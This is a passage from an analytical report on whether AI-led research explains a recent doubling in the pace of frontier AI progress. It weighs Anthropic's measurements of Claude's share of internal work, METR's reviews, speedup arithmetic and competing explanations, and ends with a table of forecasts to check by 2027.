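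Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted the data that could show whether AI was improving pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that releasing this material could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

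Anthropic's own estimates had also been moving towards a factor of two. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

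### Measuring AI's share of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how a lab divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured AI's share of the research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate Claude evaluator rated that work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone).

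By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The rise is steep, but Anthropic's own model did the rating. The share of tasks Claude led also doesn't measure its contribution to progress, because choosing the right experiment may matter more than leading many routine ones.

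Other measures have similar weaknesses. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the quality of each line has not changed, coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model Kwa tried. Kwa gives this as a personal opinion, and some colleagues dispute it. Surveys are less convincing. METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

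Cotra works backwards from the overall pace to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. If a share s of the normal logarithmic growth in effective compute comes from training compute and that part doesn't speed up, doubling the total requires efficiency to improve

(2 − s) / (1 − s)

times as fast. This is 2.5 when s is a third and 3 when s is a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

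Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. A tenfold speedup means each researcher does ten days of thinking and typing in one, which is worth more than ten times the staff. Cotra's estimate depends on METR's twofold figure and would be much smaller if the true figure were 1.4.

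### Doubts about the cause

AI assistance cannot explain the speedup of 2024. Popst argues that the capability index accelerated at least 18 months before coding agents helped researchers much, and that labs may be getting temporary gains from expensive methods they had barely used before. This account fits the evidence for 2024 and 2025 well, but it is less persuasive for the further speedup METR measured after those methods were already in wide use.

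Another objection is that Anthropic's curve may include a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit well with a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's statement that AI did not significantly help the people behind the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. If both are right, AI can explain at most the steeper slope after the jump. That would still be a large effect, but METR's figure of 1.9 would overstate it.

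The effect might also feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into steps: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks the recent data strongly support the first step. He is less sure of the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit research later, and some methods may work only at larger training scales.

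Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the loop to be strong. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. After METR's report, all of them forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. They were badly surprised, and they give several possible reasons for the error but say they could not reach strong conclusions about it.

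If AI-led research is now the main cause, claim (c) is harder to defend, because the lab with the best internal model would improve fastest and its lead should grow. If the labs differ only by delay, the others should show a similar speedup a few months after Anthropic. The table lists these forecasts with the others and, where a forecaster gave no date, includes an estimate of when the evidence should be available.

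| Account | Predicted observation | When to look | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning caught up from a small base | Time horizons return to doubling about every seven months | End of 2027 | No slowdown yet |
| Long context replaces learning on the job | An agent with a year of records beats one with a short handover note | Once such records fit in the window | Untested |
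| Longer thinking | The best models cost a growing share of what a person would charge | During 2027 | One very expensive leader, no trend data |
| Better pretraining | New abilities and a faster-rising index at a loss of 0.68–0.70 | April–May 2027 at the recent pace, 2028 at the average pace since GPT-4 | Loss of about 0.76 |
| OpenAI's pretraining was making up lost time | The loss falls by much less than 0.156 a year | End of 2027 | Too early to tell |
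| AI-led research | Progress exceeds twice the old pace, and AI leads most research work | End of 2027 | About twice at Anthropic, with AI leading 26% of the work in August |
| Labs differ only by delay | Other labs match Anthropic's speedup and the gap does not widen | Mid-2027 | 1.9 times for Anthropic, 1.4 with all developers included |
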